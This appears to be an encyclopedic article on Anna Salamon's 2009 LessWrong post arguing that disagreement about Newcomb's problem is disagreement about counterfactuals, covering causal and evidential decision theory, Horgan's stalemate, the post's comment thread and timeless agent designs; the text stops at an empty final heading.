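# Anna Salamon's "Confusion about Newcomb is confusion about counterfactuals" (2009)

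## Newcomb's problem and counterfactuals before August 2009

"Confusion about Newcomb is confusion about counterfactuals" is a short essay that Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published in late August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. It concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that philosophers have argued over since 1969, and counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if the facts were different. Salamon argued that people who disagree about the puzzle disagree about which altered world to imagine when they ask what would happen "if" the chooser acted otherwise. Philosophers had connected Newcomb's problem to counterfactuals by 1976, and Terence Horgan argued for nearly the same thesis as Salamon's in 1981.

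### The boxes and the two calculations

A chooser faces two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000, and the other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast.

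| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. He never published it, according to Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010), but he discussed it at length with philosophers and physicists. One of them, Robert Nozick, published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that they split nearly evenly over what it was. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

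Nozick's two principles were dominance and expected utility. Dominance favours an act that does better than its rival in every possible state of the world. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so dominance favours two-boxing. Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability, and which act it favours here depends on which probability is used.

Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, takes a predictor who is right 99% of the time and uses conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each state given that the chooser performs the act. The sums are then:

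- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff by a wide margin, and at these payoffs it would still have the higher one with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act it would most like to learn it had chosen.

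The rival calculation starts from the fact that the predictor has finished its work. Let *p* be the chooser's probability that the million is in the closed box. Since nothing the chooser does now can move money in or out, *p* is the same for both acts:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects.

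CDT's supporters have their own cases, in which conditioning on the act looks foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes medical versions of the problem, where an illness and an attractive behaviour have a common cause and neither causes the other. Suppose a gene causes both lung disease and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. Quitting would be evidence that a smoker lacks the gene, but it would not change the smoker's genes. Quitting still has the higher expected utility in a simple EDT calculation like the one above.

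EDT and CDT assign the same value to the act the chooser is going to perform and differ only over the other act. If someone is sure of one-boxing and trusts the predictor, *p* is 0.99. Both methods then value one-boxing at $990,000, but EDT values two-boxing at $11,000 and CDT values it at $991,000. If the chooser is instead sure of two-boxing, *p* is 0.01. Both methods then value two-boxing at $11,000, but EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and CDT values it at $10,000.

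### What else changes

To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we need a rule for what else to change along with the act. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, shows how hard it is to change nothing else. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together fix what a person chooses. So if the person had chosen differently, either something would have broken the laws or the universe would have started out differently. Both options sound wrong, but the standard theories of counterfactuals have to accept one of them.

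In ordinary talk, people change what they hold fixed in a counterfactual without noticing. The paper *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example from the philosopher Kent Bach. A man who insists on eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which lets the past differ to fit the supposed change in the present. But he can also say that if he had got up at six, he would have been tired all day. This second counterfactual keeps the midnight bedtime fixed and changes only what happens later.

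David Lewis discussed the difference in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). He held that counterfactuals are vague, and that a standard way of resolving the vagueness works in most contexts, while some special contexts call for a backtracking resolution. The standard resolution holds the past fixed, and Lewis wanted to explain why. On his account, a counterfactual is about the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposed event happens. Suppose someone struck a match, and consider a world where they didn't. That world can match our past perfectly until a moment before the strike, then diverge through one tiny breach of natural law, such as a neuron failing to fire. Matching our future perfectly would take many more breaches, because a struck match leaves smoke, heat, light and memories, and each would need a separate breach to fake it. The closest worlds therefore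 share our past and differ from ours afterwards.

In Newcomb's problem, the standard resolution of a counterfactual holds the contents of the closed box fixed and changes only the choice, so someone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking two. A backtracking resolution holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the prediction vary with the choice, so the same person would have had $999,000 less by taking two.

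### Two kinds of expected utility

The use of counterfactuals in a theory of choice began with a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker suggested that expected utility should use the probability of a conditional ("if I did *A*, then *S* would obtain") instead of the conditional probability of *S* given *A*. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in a paper that circulated from Northwestern University in 1976 and appeared in a book as *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if he performed it.

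They then separate two quantities. *V*, or value, uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of an act would be. *U*, or utility, uses the probabilities of counterfactuals and measures how well the act would serve the chooser's goals:

- *V*(*A*) = sum over states *S* of P(*S* given *A*) × the worth of *A* and *S* together
- *U*(*A*) = sum over states *S* of P(if *A* were done, *S* would obtain) × the worth of *A* and *S* together

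In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not cause the prediction. The probability that the predictor would have predicted one-boxing is therefore the same whether the chooser were to take one box or two. In both cases it equals the probability that the predictor did predict one-boxing. *U* thus favors two-boxing, as dominance does, and Gibbard and Harper concluded that *U* is the genuine expected utility and that two-boxing is rational.

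The formula for *U* does not produce that result by itself. If its counterfactuals are allowed to backtrack, the probability that the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing, if the chooser were to one-box, rises to 0.99, and *U* gives the same $990,000 and $11,000 as *V*. *Two-boxing is irrational* makes the related point that a chooser who has not yet decided seems entitled to say both "if I were to one-box I would get a million" and "if I were to two-box I would get just a thousand". Gibbard and Harper have to say that the conditional about the act the chooser will not perform is false, and only the non-backtracking reading lets them do so. The paper expresses doubt that English works this way but allows that they may stipulate that reading. That seems a fair concession, but it leaves open why a chooser should be guided by the stipulated kind of conditional and not the other.

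Lewis, a two-boxer, described the disagreement slightly differently. In a 1981 paper he wrote that indicative conditionals convince one-boxers ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire"), while counterfactual conditionals convince two-boxers like himself ("if I took only one box I would be poorer by a thousand"). On this view, the one-boxer is reasoning from an indicative conditional rather than a nonstandard counterfactual.

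### Horgan's stalemate

Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) applied Lewis's two resolutions to Newcomb's problem and reached the opposite conclusion from Lewis. *Against Newcomb*, by the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), quotes and summarises Horgan's essays on the problem at length. In the first two, Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts that call for backtracking. He granted that the contents of the closed box do not depend causally on the act, but he thought another kind of dependence was at least as important. He argued that if the chooser is certain the predictor was right, the contents of the box depend logically on what the chooser does.

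Horgan defends the backtracking reading on the grounds that the chooser knows, or finds extremely probable, that the act will match the forecast, without having any evidence about which act it will be. He later named this act-independent knowledge. A person who has it can set aside the two cells of the table in which the predictor errs, leaving a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. thiagovscoelho objects that nobody could have such knowledge, since "I will act as predicted" must rest on a premise about how one will act. That looks too strict, because a long record of correct forecasts is evidence that the next one will be correct, whichever act it predicts. thiagovscoelho replies that any mechanism linking forecast to act either removes the choice or leaves it open enough to rule out the knowledge, but the ordinary version of the problem requires only high probability.

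Horgan's second essay, "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" (1985), is more pessimistic about settling the matter. It restates the dispute in terms of what the chooser has the power to do when the predictor is certain to be right. The two-boxer reasons that the million is either there or not. If it is there, the chooser has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000; if it is not, $1,000 or nothing. Taking both boxes is therefore better either way. The one-boxer reasons that the chooser has no power to falsify the forecast, so the outcomes within the chooser's power are $1,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one. Each argument is sound given its own notion of power, and each notion depends on one of the two readings of "would," so Horgan again saw "no way to avoid stalemate."

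Horgan tried to make the one-boxer's notion vivid with the example of a hungry prisoner who is to die tomorrow. The open box holds a delicious meal. The closed box holds a note that will free him if the predictor, who is certainly right, foresaw that he would leave the meal. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would reluctantly leave it. He may well be right, but a two-boxer can attribute that choice to fear.

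So Horgan had already made the diagnosis that Salamon offered in 2009. He held that the counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem have two legitimate readings, that each reading yields one of the two answers, and (by 1985) that neither party can refute the other without assuming its own reading. But he asked which reading the chooser's situation calls for, while she asked which one a designer should build into an agent. He also took a side. He was a one-boxer in 1981 and remained one in the last of the three Newcomb papers in his *Essays on Paradoxes* (2017), where he called the problem a conflict between norms that both belong to practical rationality. By then, his reason for one-boxing was that he would rather regret losing $1,000 than losing a million.

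The link between backtracking and Newcomb's problem was soon widely known. The philosopher of religion William Lane Craig used it in theology, arguing that if one-boxing is right, then so are those who hold that God's foreknowledge depends counterfactually on what people will do. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, described as the usual view that the right answer is determined by whether the forecast depends counterfactually on the choice. John Martin Fischer had denied this, claiming that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes on grounds of dominance. Carlson replied that the argument, though ingenious, fails. The exchange matters because, if Fischer was right, two people could agree on every counterfactual about the boxes and still choose differently.

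### Two Bayes nets

Other writers argued that the problem is badly stated. They gave a "no-box" reply, usually because they thought the set-up specifies either too little or too much to have a solution. Maitzen and Wilson also gave this reply in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, but they argued that the set-up generates a regress and so never describes a choice.

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, and the physicist Gregory Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, made a more constructive argument of this kind in their 2010 paper, which came out some months after Salamon's post. They used Bayes nets, diagrams in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it. Newcomb's problem has two variables in their treatment, the chooser's act *y* and the forecast *g*, and there are two ways to build up the joint probability of both:

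- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* given *y*) × P(*y*). The prediction algorithm fixes how *g* goes with *y*, and the chooser sets P(*y*). With an accurate enough algorithm the chooser does best by one-boxing. Wolpert and Benford give this reasoning to a character they name Fearful.
- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) × P(*g*). The chooser sets the first factor, the predictor sets the second, and neither constrains the other. The chooser does best by two-boxing. This is the reasoning of Realist.

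The two cannot both hold, because if the forecast matches the act 99% of the time whichever act it is, then the probability of *g* varies with *y*, and under Realist's equation it does not. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the principles of expected utility and dominance never clash. They argue that people state the problem loosely and fill in the missing structure in one of two ways, so each side reasons correctly about a different game. They add that neither the predictor's accuracy nor the order of events affects this, and the analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice. Benford recalled Newcomb saying that he would just take the closed box, because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

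Many two-boxers would deny that Realist represents their view. They grant that the act and the forecast match 99% of the time, but their argument rests on the forecast being in the past, a fact that an analysis leaves out if it ignores the order of events. They can also draw a third diagram. Nozick observed in a 1969 footnote that the chooser's earlier state partly explains both the act and the contents of the box. If that state has its own variable, with one arrow to the forecast and another to the act, the correlation no longer contradicts the independence of the box. Learning of the act provides evidence about the forecast, but intervening to change the act would leave the forecast the same.

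## The August 2009 post and its argument

### Yudkowsky's exercise

Salamon's post came out of an exercise set by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and would start LessWrong in 2009. In about August 2008 he asked Salamon and Steve Rayhawk to try to solve Newcomb's problem together, without showing them his own answer, timeless decision theory. Salamon later gave three purposes for the exercise: to get some idea of how good the pair were at research on "friendly AI" (AI whose goals are safe for people), to practise explaining familiar notions in terms of simpler ones, and to check whether outsiders tend to arrive at Yudkowsky's theory independently or come up with anything new. The check of independence was weak because the pair knew what Yudkowsky had already published on blogs, and Salamon called those clues "rather substantial".

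Salamon and Rayhawk, with brief help from Liron Shapira, wrote many notes, which then sat on their hard drives. On 25 August 2009 Salamon posted an outline of a LessWrong sequence that would put the notes in order. The outline already stated her thesis about Newcomb's problem, and about twelve hours later she published the short post that argues for it. She wrote that Yudkowsky or two other LessWrong contributors, Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, had independently developed most of the sequence's content, and that she had learned a bit of it from their recent posts. She aimed to present it more fully and clearly.

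### Joe and the two surgeries

The post presents Newcomb's problem as a story about a man called Joe. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for the predictor, scans Joe's brain, puts down two boxes and leaves, and a trustworthy bystander explains the rules. LessWrong readers knew the set-up from Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), where Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Salamon asks whether Joe should take one box or two if he wants the most money.

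Salamon starts by interpreting "should". She takes the question of what Joe should do to mean how much he would make if he took one box and how much he would make if he took both. But it is unclear which world "if he took one box" refers to. Joe is a deterministic physical system, so his present state and his surroundings settle what he will do. There is no "Physically Irreducible Moment of Choice" at which the same Joe, with exactly the same past, can go either way. If there were, we could count the money in the branch he didn't take. Instead, we have to construct a world in which he acts differently, and the facts about Joe don't determine how to construct it.

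Salamon calls the construction "world-surgery". Suppose that Joe is about to take both boxes. We reach in by magic, alter the world so that he takes one, and watch how much he gets. Two ways of doing this seem obvious to her:

- **Act-only surgery:** after Omega has left, we change which boxes Joe takes and leave the forecast alone.
- **Joint surgery:** we change which boxes Joe takes and the forecast as well.

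Because Joe is about to take both boxes, and Omega predicts well, the closed box is empty. The possible worlds then look like this:

| World | Forecast | Closed box | Joe takes | Joe gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Two-boxing | Empty | Both | $1,000 |
| Only the act changed | Two-boxing | Empty | Closed box | $0 |
| Act and forecast changed, box left alone | One-boxing | Empty | Closed box | $0 |
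| Act, forecast and contents changed | One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Closed box | $1,000,000 |

The third row is included because Salamon's description of the joint surgery is incomplete. She mentions changing the act and the prediction after Omega's departure. But by then Omega has already filled the box or left it empty based on the original prediction, so the surgeon has to change the contents too.

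Her other description of the joint surgery avoids the problem. She says we could equivalently alter Joe's brain before the scan, so that Omega would foresee one-boxing and put in the million in the ordinary way. The two descriptions give the same payoff, provided the late surgery also puts the million in the box. But the late version has to change several things separately and make them match, while the early version changes only Joe's brain, and the other changes follow by ordinary cause and effect. Even a firm supporter of causal decision theory can agree that Joe would be richer if someone had altered his brain before the scan.

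Salamon also makes the comparison for someone who does not know what Omega predicted. In that case, the act-only surgery favours two-boxing and the joint surgery favours one-boxing. The surgeries correspond to the two readings of "would" that Horgan distinguished in 1981, though Salamon reaches them from determinism rather than from Lewis's theory of similar worlds.

Salamon concludes that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are disagreeing about which surgery to consider when working out what Joe should do. She does not treat the two surgeries as a final list, and she sets out three alternatives in *Decision theory*, a later post in the sequence.

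### How much of the disagreement this explains

Salamon does not say in the post which surgery is right, so the reader still doesn't know how many boxes to take. Choosing a surgery is not obviously easier than choosing how many boxes to take. If we ask which surgery we *should* use, and read that "should" as another counterfactual, we need a surgery to evaluate it. Salamon was aware of something like this problem. Her outline describes a regress in which designers who start with different decision theories build agents with different decision theories. She thought that following the regress would be informative, but left that for later posts.

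Still, the new question is more precise, and it locates the disagreement differently than Wolpert and Benford do. They had posted a version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* in April 2009, four months before Salamon's post. They argue that the two sides have different games in mind, and that fully specifying the game would end the argument. Salamon thinks the two sides may agree about everything in the actual world, including the scan, the forecast and the empty box, and still disagree about what Joe would have got if he had chosen differently. Her account seems to describe most one-boxers and two-boxers better, since they go on arguing after they have agreed on the set-up.

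It is less clear that anyone needs to be confused. The philosopher Pruss (2010) gives the example of Tamara, who takes both boxes. If the forecast does not depend counterfactually on her choice, she would have got less by taking only one box, because the predictor would still have made the same prediction. Pruss says she would also have got a lot more if she had been a one-boxer. He distinguishes supposing that Tamara one-boxes on this occasion from supposing that she is disposed to one-box in cases like this one, so both counterfactuals can be true.

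Salamon's surgeries closely match this distinction. The act-only surgery changes what Joe does on this occasion, while altering his brain before the scan changes his disposition. A two-boxer can therefore accept the results of both surgeries and say that once the boxes are on the ground, Joe can choose only his act. On this view, Joe may well wish he had been a different kind of person, but that wish gives him no reason to give up the $1,000.

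One commenter on Salamon's post made a similar comparison with revenge. People treat someone better if they think he is vengeful, much as Omega puts in the million for the type of person who takes one box. The intention to take revenge influences others until they have made their irreversible choices. After that, revenge cannot undo what they did, although it may discourage the next person. The comparison is useful because many people can see both why it helps to be vengeful and why revenge looks pointless when the time comes to take it.

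Salamon's wording survives this objection. She says that people disagree about which surgery we should *consider*, and a two-boxer who accepts both counterfactuals does refuse to consider one of them when choosing. Her title is harder to defend, because someone can know what each surgery yields and still argue that only one of them bears on the choice. That person is taking a position about rational action and need not be confused about counterfactuals.

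One-boxers who follow evidential decision theory raise a more serious difficulty, since they may not use a surgery. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes a one-boxer of this kind. He agrees that he would get $1,001,000 if he were to take both boxes, so long as the conditional does not backtrack. But he also thinks that if he *does* take both, he will most likely get just $1,000, and he acts on that. He agrees with the two-boxer about the act-only surgery but doesn't think it gives him a reason to take both boxes.

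The paper's defence of him rests on a principle about aims. Someone may have an aim that he can describe only with a counterfactual, but it justifies an action only if, together with his beliefs, it produces a second aim that he can describe without one. For example, a businessman cares only about doing better than his rival would have done in his place, and he thinks the rival would have made $1 million. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. His second aim is to make more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but does not favour either of the others.

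A person might decide to take both boxes, aiming to get more than he would by taking only the closed one. He believes the closed box is empty, so he thinks he would get nothing by taking it alone. In plain terms, then, he aims to get more than nothing. But he must accept that he will get more than nothing *if* he takes one box, because all his evidence indicates that people who do so get a million. His aim therefore gives him no reason to prefer two boxes to one.

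A two-boxer has a fairly good reply, which is that wanting to do as well as one can already means comparing what one gets with what one would get otherwise, and it is odd to say that this comparison can justify something only once it has been eliminated. But even if the principle fails, the paper's one-boxer is a problem for Salamon's thesis, because he disagrees with the two-boxer about whether counterfactuals should guide the choice at all.

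Salamon could answer that conditional probability also picks an altered world, one in which we change the act and everything the act is evidence about. That would keep the evidential one-boxer within her scheme, but it would require a different surgery. In the smoking example, a gene causes both lung disease and a taste for smoking. If we alter a smoker's brain so that he quits, he keeps the gene, but if we change whatever quitting is evidence about, he probably loses it. The brain surgery therefore gives him no health reason to quit, whereas the evidential surgery does, at least on the simple version of evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem both surgeries favour taking one box, so they are easy to confuse.

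### What the commenters said

The post drew 42 comments. The longest discussion began with a commenter called Psychohistorian, who argued that Newcomb's problem involves causation but is stated so that nobody may call it causation. One choice goes with a full box and the other with an empty one, but the connection lies in Omega's method of prediction, which is left unexplained, and is stipulated not to be causal. Psychohistorian thought the difficulty was therefore "essentially linguistic" and would become trivial if we understood how Omega predicts. On this view, the smoking case has the same flaw in reverse, because we have to treat the choice to smoke as relevant to the disease while assuming that it isn't.

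Salamon replied that she was not trying to put causation in a black box. She wanted to know what computation people are doing when they conclude that their choices can "cause" something to be different, and which similar agents we would find it useful to design. She wrote that she was discussing counterfactuals because there is more than one way to build an agent that works out what "would" happen if it took one box.

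Another commenter tried to show that the problem makes sense for a machine by proposing a tournament like those run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Each entrant would submit a deterministic program. The organiser, playing Omega, would study or simulate the program, fill the boxes accordingly, and pay the entrant whatever the program won. The commenter was confident that nobody would submit a program that took both boxes if the stakes were high enough. Psychohistorian answered that causal decision theory can handle this case, since submitting a one-boxing program causes the organiser to put in the money.

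That is right about the entrant, who acts before the organiser fills the boxes, but not about the program, which runs afterwards. A program that reasoned by causal decision theory at that point would take both boxes, and its owner would get $1,000. The entrant is like a surgeon who can alter Joe's brain before the scan, and the program is like Joe. So the tournament gives a good reason to *build* a one-boxer, but leaves open what an existing program should conclude when it looks at the boxes.

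Other commenters denied that the choice has to cause anything. One pointed out that Joe's earlier state causes both the forecast and the choice, so the two match without any influence running backwards in time. The same commenter added that if the arguments on LessWrong convince a reader to take one box, they also lead Omega to predict that choice. A commenter with a similar view compared Omega to someone who finds crystals growing in left-handed and right-handed spirals, works out which are left-handed, and marks those with ink just below where the spiral starts.

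This seems the most natural account of how a predictor could work, but it does not settle which surgery to use. Changing Joe's act after the common cause has taken effect leaves the contents of the box as they were, while changing the common cause changes the contents too. Two-boxers have long accepted that the act and the forecast have a common cause, and they use this as part of their case. In *The philosopher’s paradox*, however, Viger, Hoefer and Viger use a common-cause structure to argue for one-boxing.

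One commenter returned to the meaning of "should". It might mean what would be best for Joe regardless of what is possible, in which case he should plan to take one box and then have someone change his brain to make him take both. Or it might mean what would be best among the things that can actually happen, in which case he should take one. The commenter found the second meaning more natural but could see the appeal of the first. This is close to Salamon's own diagnosis, but it adds a reason to prefer the joint surgery. A two-boxer will not accept that reason as it stands, because if Joe is deterministic and about to take both boxes, his taking one cannot actually happen either.

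Commenters argued about the bystander in the story, which Salamon probably did not intend. Omega scanned Joe, but Salamon does not mention it scanning the bystander. One commenter concluded that a bystander who wants Joe to make as much money as possible should tell him to take both boxes, since Omega has already made its prediction. Others objected that Omega predicts Joe's response to the whole situation, including any advice he gets and any poster behind the boxes telling him to take both. The first commenter agreed that this might be a purer version of the problem but said it was not the one in the post. In the story as written, the bystander should recommend one box if and only if Omega had scanned the bystander's brain too.

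The objection is fair, and it shows what the act-only surgery would look like without magic. The bystander's advice reaches Joe after the scan, and Omega did not take it into account. If the advice works, Joe really does get the extra $1,000. But if such influences were common, Omega would often be wrong. One commenter therefore proposed the simplifying assumption that nothing unknown to Omega can affect Joe. Under that assumption, the act-only surgery can never happen in the story, but we can still imagine it, and two-boxers would say that imagining it is enough.

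Another commenter, Hal, thought that two surgeries were far too few. The earth might open and swallow one of the boxes. Someone might offer Joe a billion dollars to take only one, or he might reach for both and have a spasm that leaves him holding one. Hal took this to show that counterfactuals are "a weak and uncertain tool". The examples are a problem for the idea of changing Joe's act *only*, because something has to cause the new act, and some causes would also bring him other money. They are less of a problem for the contrast Salamon needs, which depends on whether the change also alters the forecast and the contents of the closed box.

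Hal also asked whether Omega could be reliable enough if the world is not deterministic. Aaronson discusses the same worry about quantum mechanics in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He says the predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities of the various choices, so the paradox would still arise if the predictor knew the quantum state of the chooser's brain. He allows that someone might use the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state, to argue that the predictor could not learn that state.

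To see how probabilities could be enough, suppose that Joe takes one box with probability *q*, and that Omega knows *q* and puts in the million with the same probability. Joe's expected payoff is then

*q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,

which is highest when he is certain to take one box. (One of the commenters mentioned a stricter rule that people often use, on which Omega puts in the million only if one-boxing is almost certain.)

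Indeterminism also affects Salamon's claim that we have to construct the world in which Joe acts differently because no such world is available from his actual past. If Joe's choice is a matter of chance, one is available. With the same past, including the same forecast and the same money in the closed box, he could take one box or both, and taking both would give him $1,000 more. A two-boxer could argue that this is the obvious world to use, and that determinism was the only reason to think there was a choice of surgeries. A one-boxer could point to the formula, where Joe does best if *q* is 1, and say that we should evaluate the probability rather than how the choice happens to turn out.

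## From two surgeries to timeless and updateless decision theory

By the time Salamon asked which surgery to use, LessWrong readers already had two fairly detailed proposals. In August 2009 Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory (TDT) soon, so he built an alternative from ideas under discussion on the site and a few of his own. It became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation one has not carried out. Yudkowsky answered on 19 August with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which summarized a theory he thought needed a "mini-book". Salamon's outline followed on 25 August, and her third post, *Decision theory*, on 6 September.

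### Why Bob needs "could" and "would"

Salamon's second post replaces Joe with Bob, an AI that someone is building to win as much as possible for them. Salamon asks whether the builder should give Bob a model of the actions he "could" take and what each "would" get him. She calls this kind of algorithm a Could/Would/Should agent, or CSA. It lists alternative actions, estimates the payoff it would get if it took each one, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

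It isn't obvious that Bob should be a CSA. Rivers, thermostats and evolution all change the world without considering alternatives, and a chess program could in principle look up a stored reply to every position. The definition also puts no condition on the estimates, so a program that switched itself off because it expected a million dollars for doing so would be a CSA. Useful CSAs presumably calculate their "woulds" in some better way, which a builder has to know before writing any code. Salamon compared people who take the usefulness of "could" and "would" for granted to students who add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, and ask why they can't.

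Bob, like Joe, is deterministic, so all but one of his options are impossible. Salamon therefore rejected the natural explanation that Bob does well by picking the best of several options that are really open to him. When Bob asks what would happen if he took one of the impossible options, he needs a way to interpret the question without predicting a violation of the laws of physics.

Several commenters replied that Bob doesn't know what he is going to do, so none of the options he considers contradicts a fact he knows. This explains how a deterministic program can consider each of its options without contradicting itself, but it doesn't tell Bob the payoff of each one. Even if he is completely unsure how many boxes he will take, he still needs to know whether to hold the contents of the closed box fixed.

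### Cutting a causal graph

Ordinary logic does not help determine the payoffs. Salamon borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about a piece of butter that someone ate yesterday and nobody had heated. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So it is true both that the butter would have melted and that it would not have melted if someone had heated it to 150°F.

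Salamon took a better method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents the world as a causal graph, a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects. In her example, the season affects whether a day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. Suppose we want to know whether more people would have gone last Wednesday if it had been sunny. We set the weather to "sunny", ignore the arrow from the season, leave the other probabilities alone, and calculate the number of beach-goers. Pearl calls this surgery. Unlike learning that Wednesday was sunny, surgery doesn't make it more likely that the season was summer.

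One commenter pointed out that this calculation gives the effect of an intervention, not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Someone about to take an aspirin who wonders whether the headache will go away is asking about an intervention. An hour later, with the headache gone, wondering whether it would have lasted without the aspirin is a counterfactual question, because it combines what did happen with a supposition that contradicts it. For counterfactuals, Pearl therefore adds a step before the surgery, in which we update the background variables on what we observed. If the beach was surprisingly crowded on that dull Wednesday, perhaps there was a festival, which would have drawn people on a sunny Wednesday too.

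The correction matters for Joe because his actual choice is evidence that the closed box is empty. An agent that is still deliberating has no act to take into account, so it needs only the simpler calculation. The correction therefore does not undermine Salamon's designs for agents, although she should not have called the beach example a Pearl counterfactual.

### Three places to cut

Pearl's method still leaves the designer to decide which variable stands for the agent's choice. Salamon described three options.

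An "actions CSA" sets its own action. Ignoring the arrows into the action also removes the action's connection with the scan, so the agent has to use the same probabilities for Omega's forecast whichever act it considers, and it takes both boxes. Salamon thought this was simply causal decision theory. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Wolfgang Schwarz credits Meek and Glymour with suggesting in 1994 that causal models could be used to formulate causal decision theory, which Pearl later endorsed. Schwarz finds three problems with the suggestion and thinks that fixing them leads back to more or less the theories that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s.

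Yudkowsky complained that an agent of this kind can make bad predictions. Suppose half of all previous players took one box, and the agent uses that rate as its probability that the million is there. It expects $501,000 from taking both boxes but gets $1,000. A causal decision theorist can avoid the mistake by noticing that he is leaning toward taking both boxes and lowering the probability.

An "innards CSA" sets the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. This surgery alters Joe's brain before the scan, so the agent takes one box.

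A "timeless" or "algorithm-output" CSA sets the result of the abstract calculation it carries out. If Omega predicts by running the same calculation, its prediction also depends on that result, so the agent again takes one box.

Salamon used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to distinguish the innards design from the timeless one. The agent plays against Clippy, LessWrong's stock example of an AI that cares only about paperclips, and each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other does. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* used payoffs in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, defecting gains a player 1 point whatever the other does. In Salamon's case, Clippy cannot scan the agent, and the agent's innards have no physical effect on what Clippy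 does, but Clippy may be running the same algorithm as the agent.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Clippy, if probably running the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its physical innards | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of its algorithm | Takes one box | Cooperates |

Let *r* be the probability that Clippy's move comes from the same algorithm as the agent's, and suppose that the two moves are otherwise independent. Cooperating gains the agent 4 points if the algorithms match, because both players get 5 instead of 1, and loses it 1 point if they don't. Cooperating is therefore better when 4*r* is greater than 1 − *r*, which means when *r* is above 20%. So a timeless agent cooperates only when its own choice makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs, and that isn't the case with everyone, or even with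 every other timeless agent.

Much of the discussion under Salamon's post was about hardware errors. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the agent, which would then run a slightly different algorithm from the one it thinks it is running. One commenter wanted an extra variable for which algorithm the agent is really running. Another replied that Pearl's graphs already allow for unknown independent influences on every variable. In practice, rare errors only lower *r* a little, though the commenter who raised the problem was right that an agent should be able to represent it.

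Another commenter described a different Omega, which looks only at a coloured dot on the chooser's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental dysfunction that makes people answer "one box!" to every question. A blue dot has always gone with a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has taken both boxes. This Omega has a perfect record, but its method doesn't depend on the chooser's reasoning. The commenter thought that all of Salamon's agents would take both boxes and would be right to do so. He suggested that people who two-box in the ordinary problem may be imagining an Omega like this one.

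Salamon replied that an innards CSA might still take one box. It asks what would have happened if its makers had built it differently at some earlier time. If that time is before Omega worked out what the dots meant, and if there are enough similar agents, different innards might have led Omega to a different rule about blue dots. What a timeless agent does depends on how it thinks Omega arrived at the rule. The commenter answered that he had ruled this out by stipulating how everyone with a working brain chose in the past. He seems right about his own example, but Salamon's reply shows that surgery on the innards is not fully specified until someone says when they are changed, which her post leaves vague.

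### Two calculators

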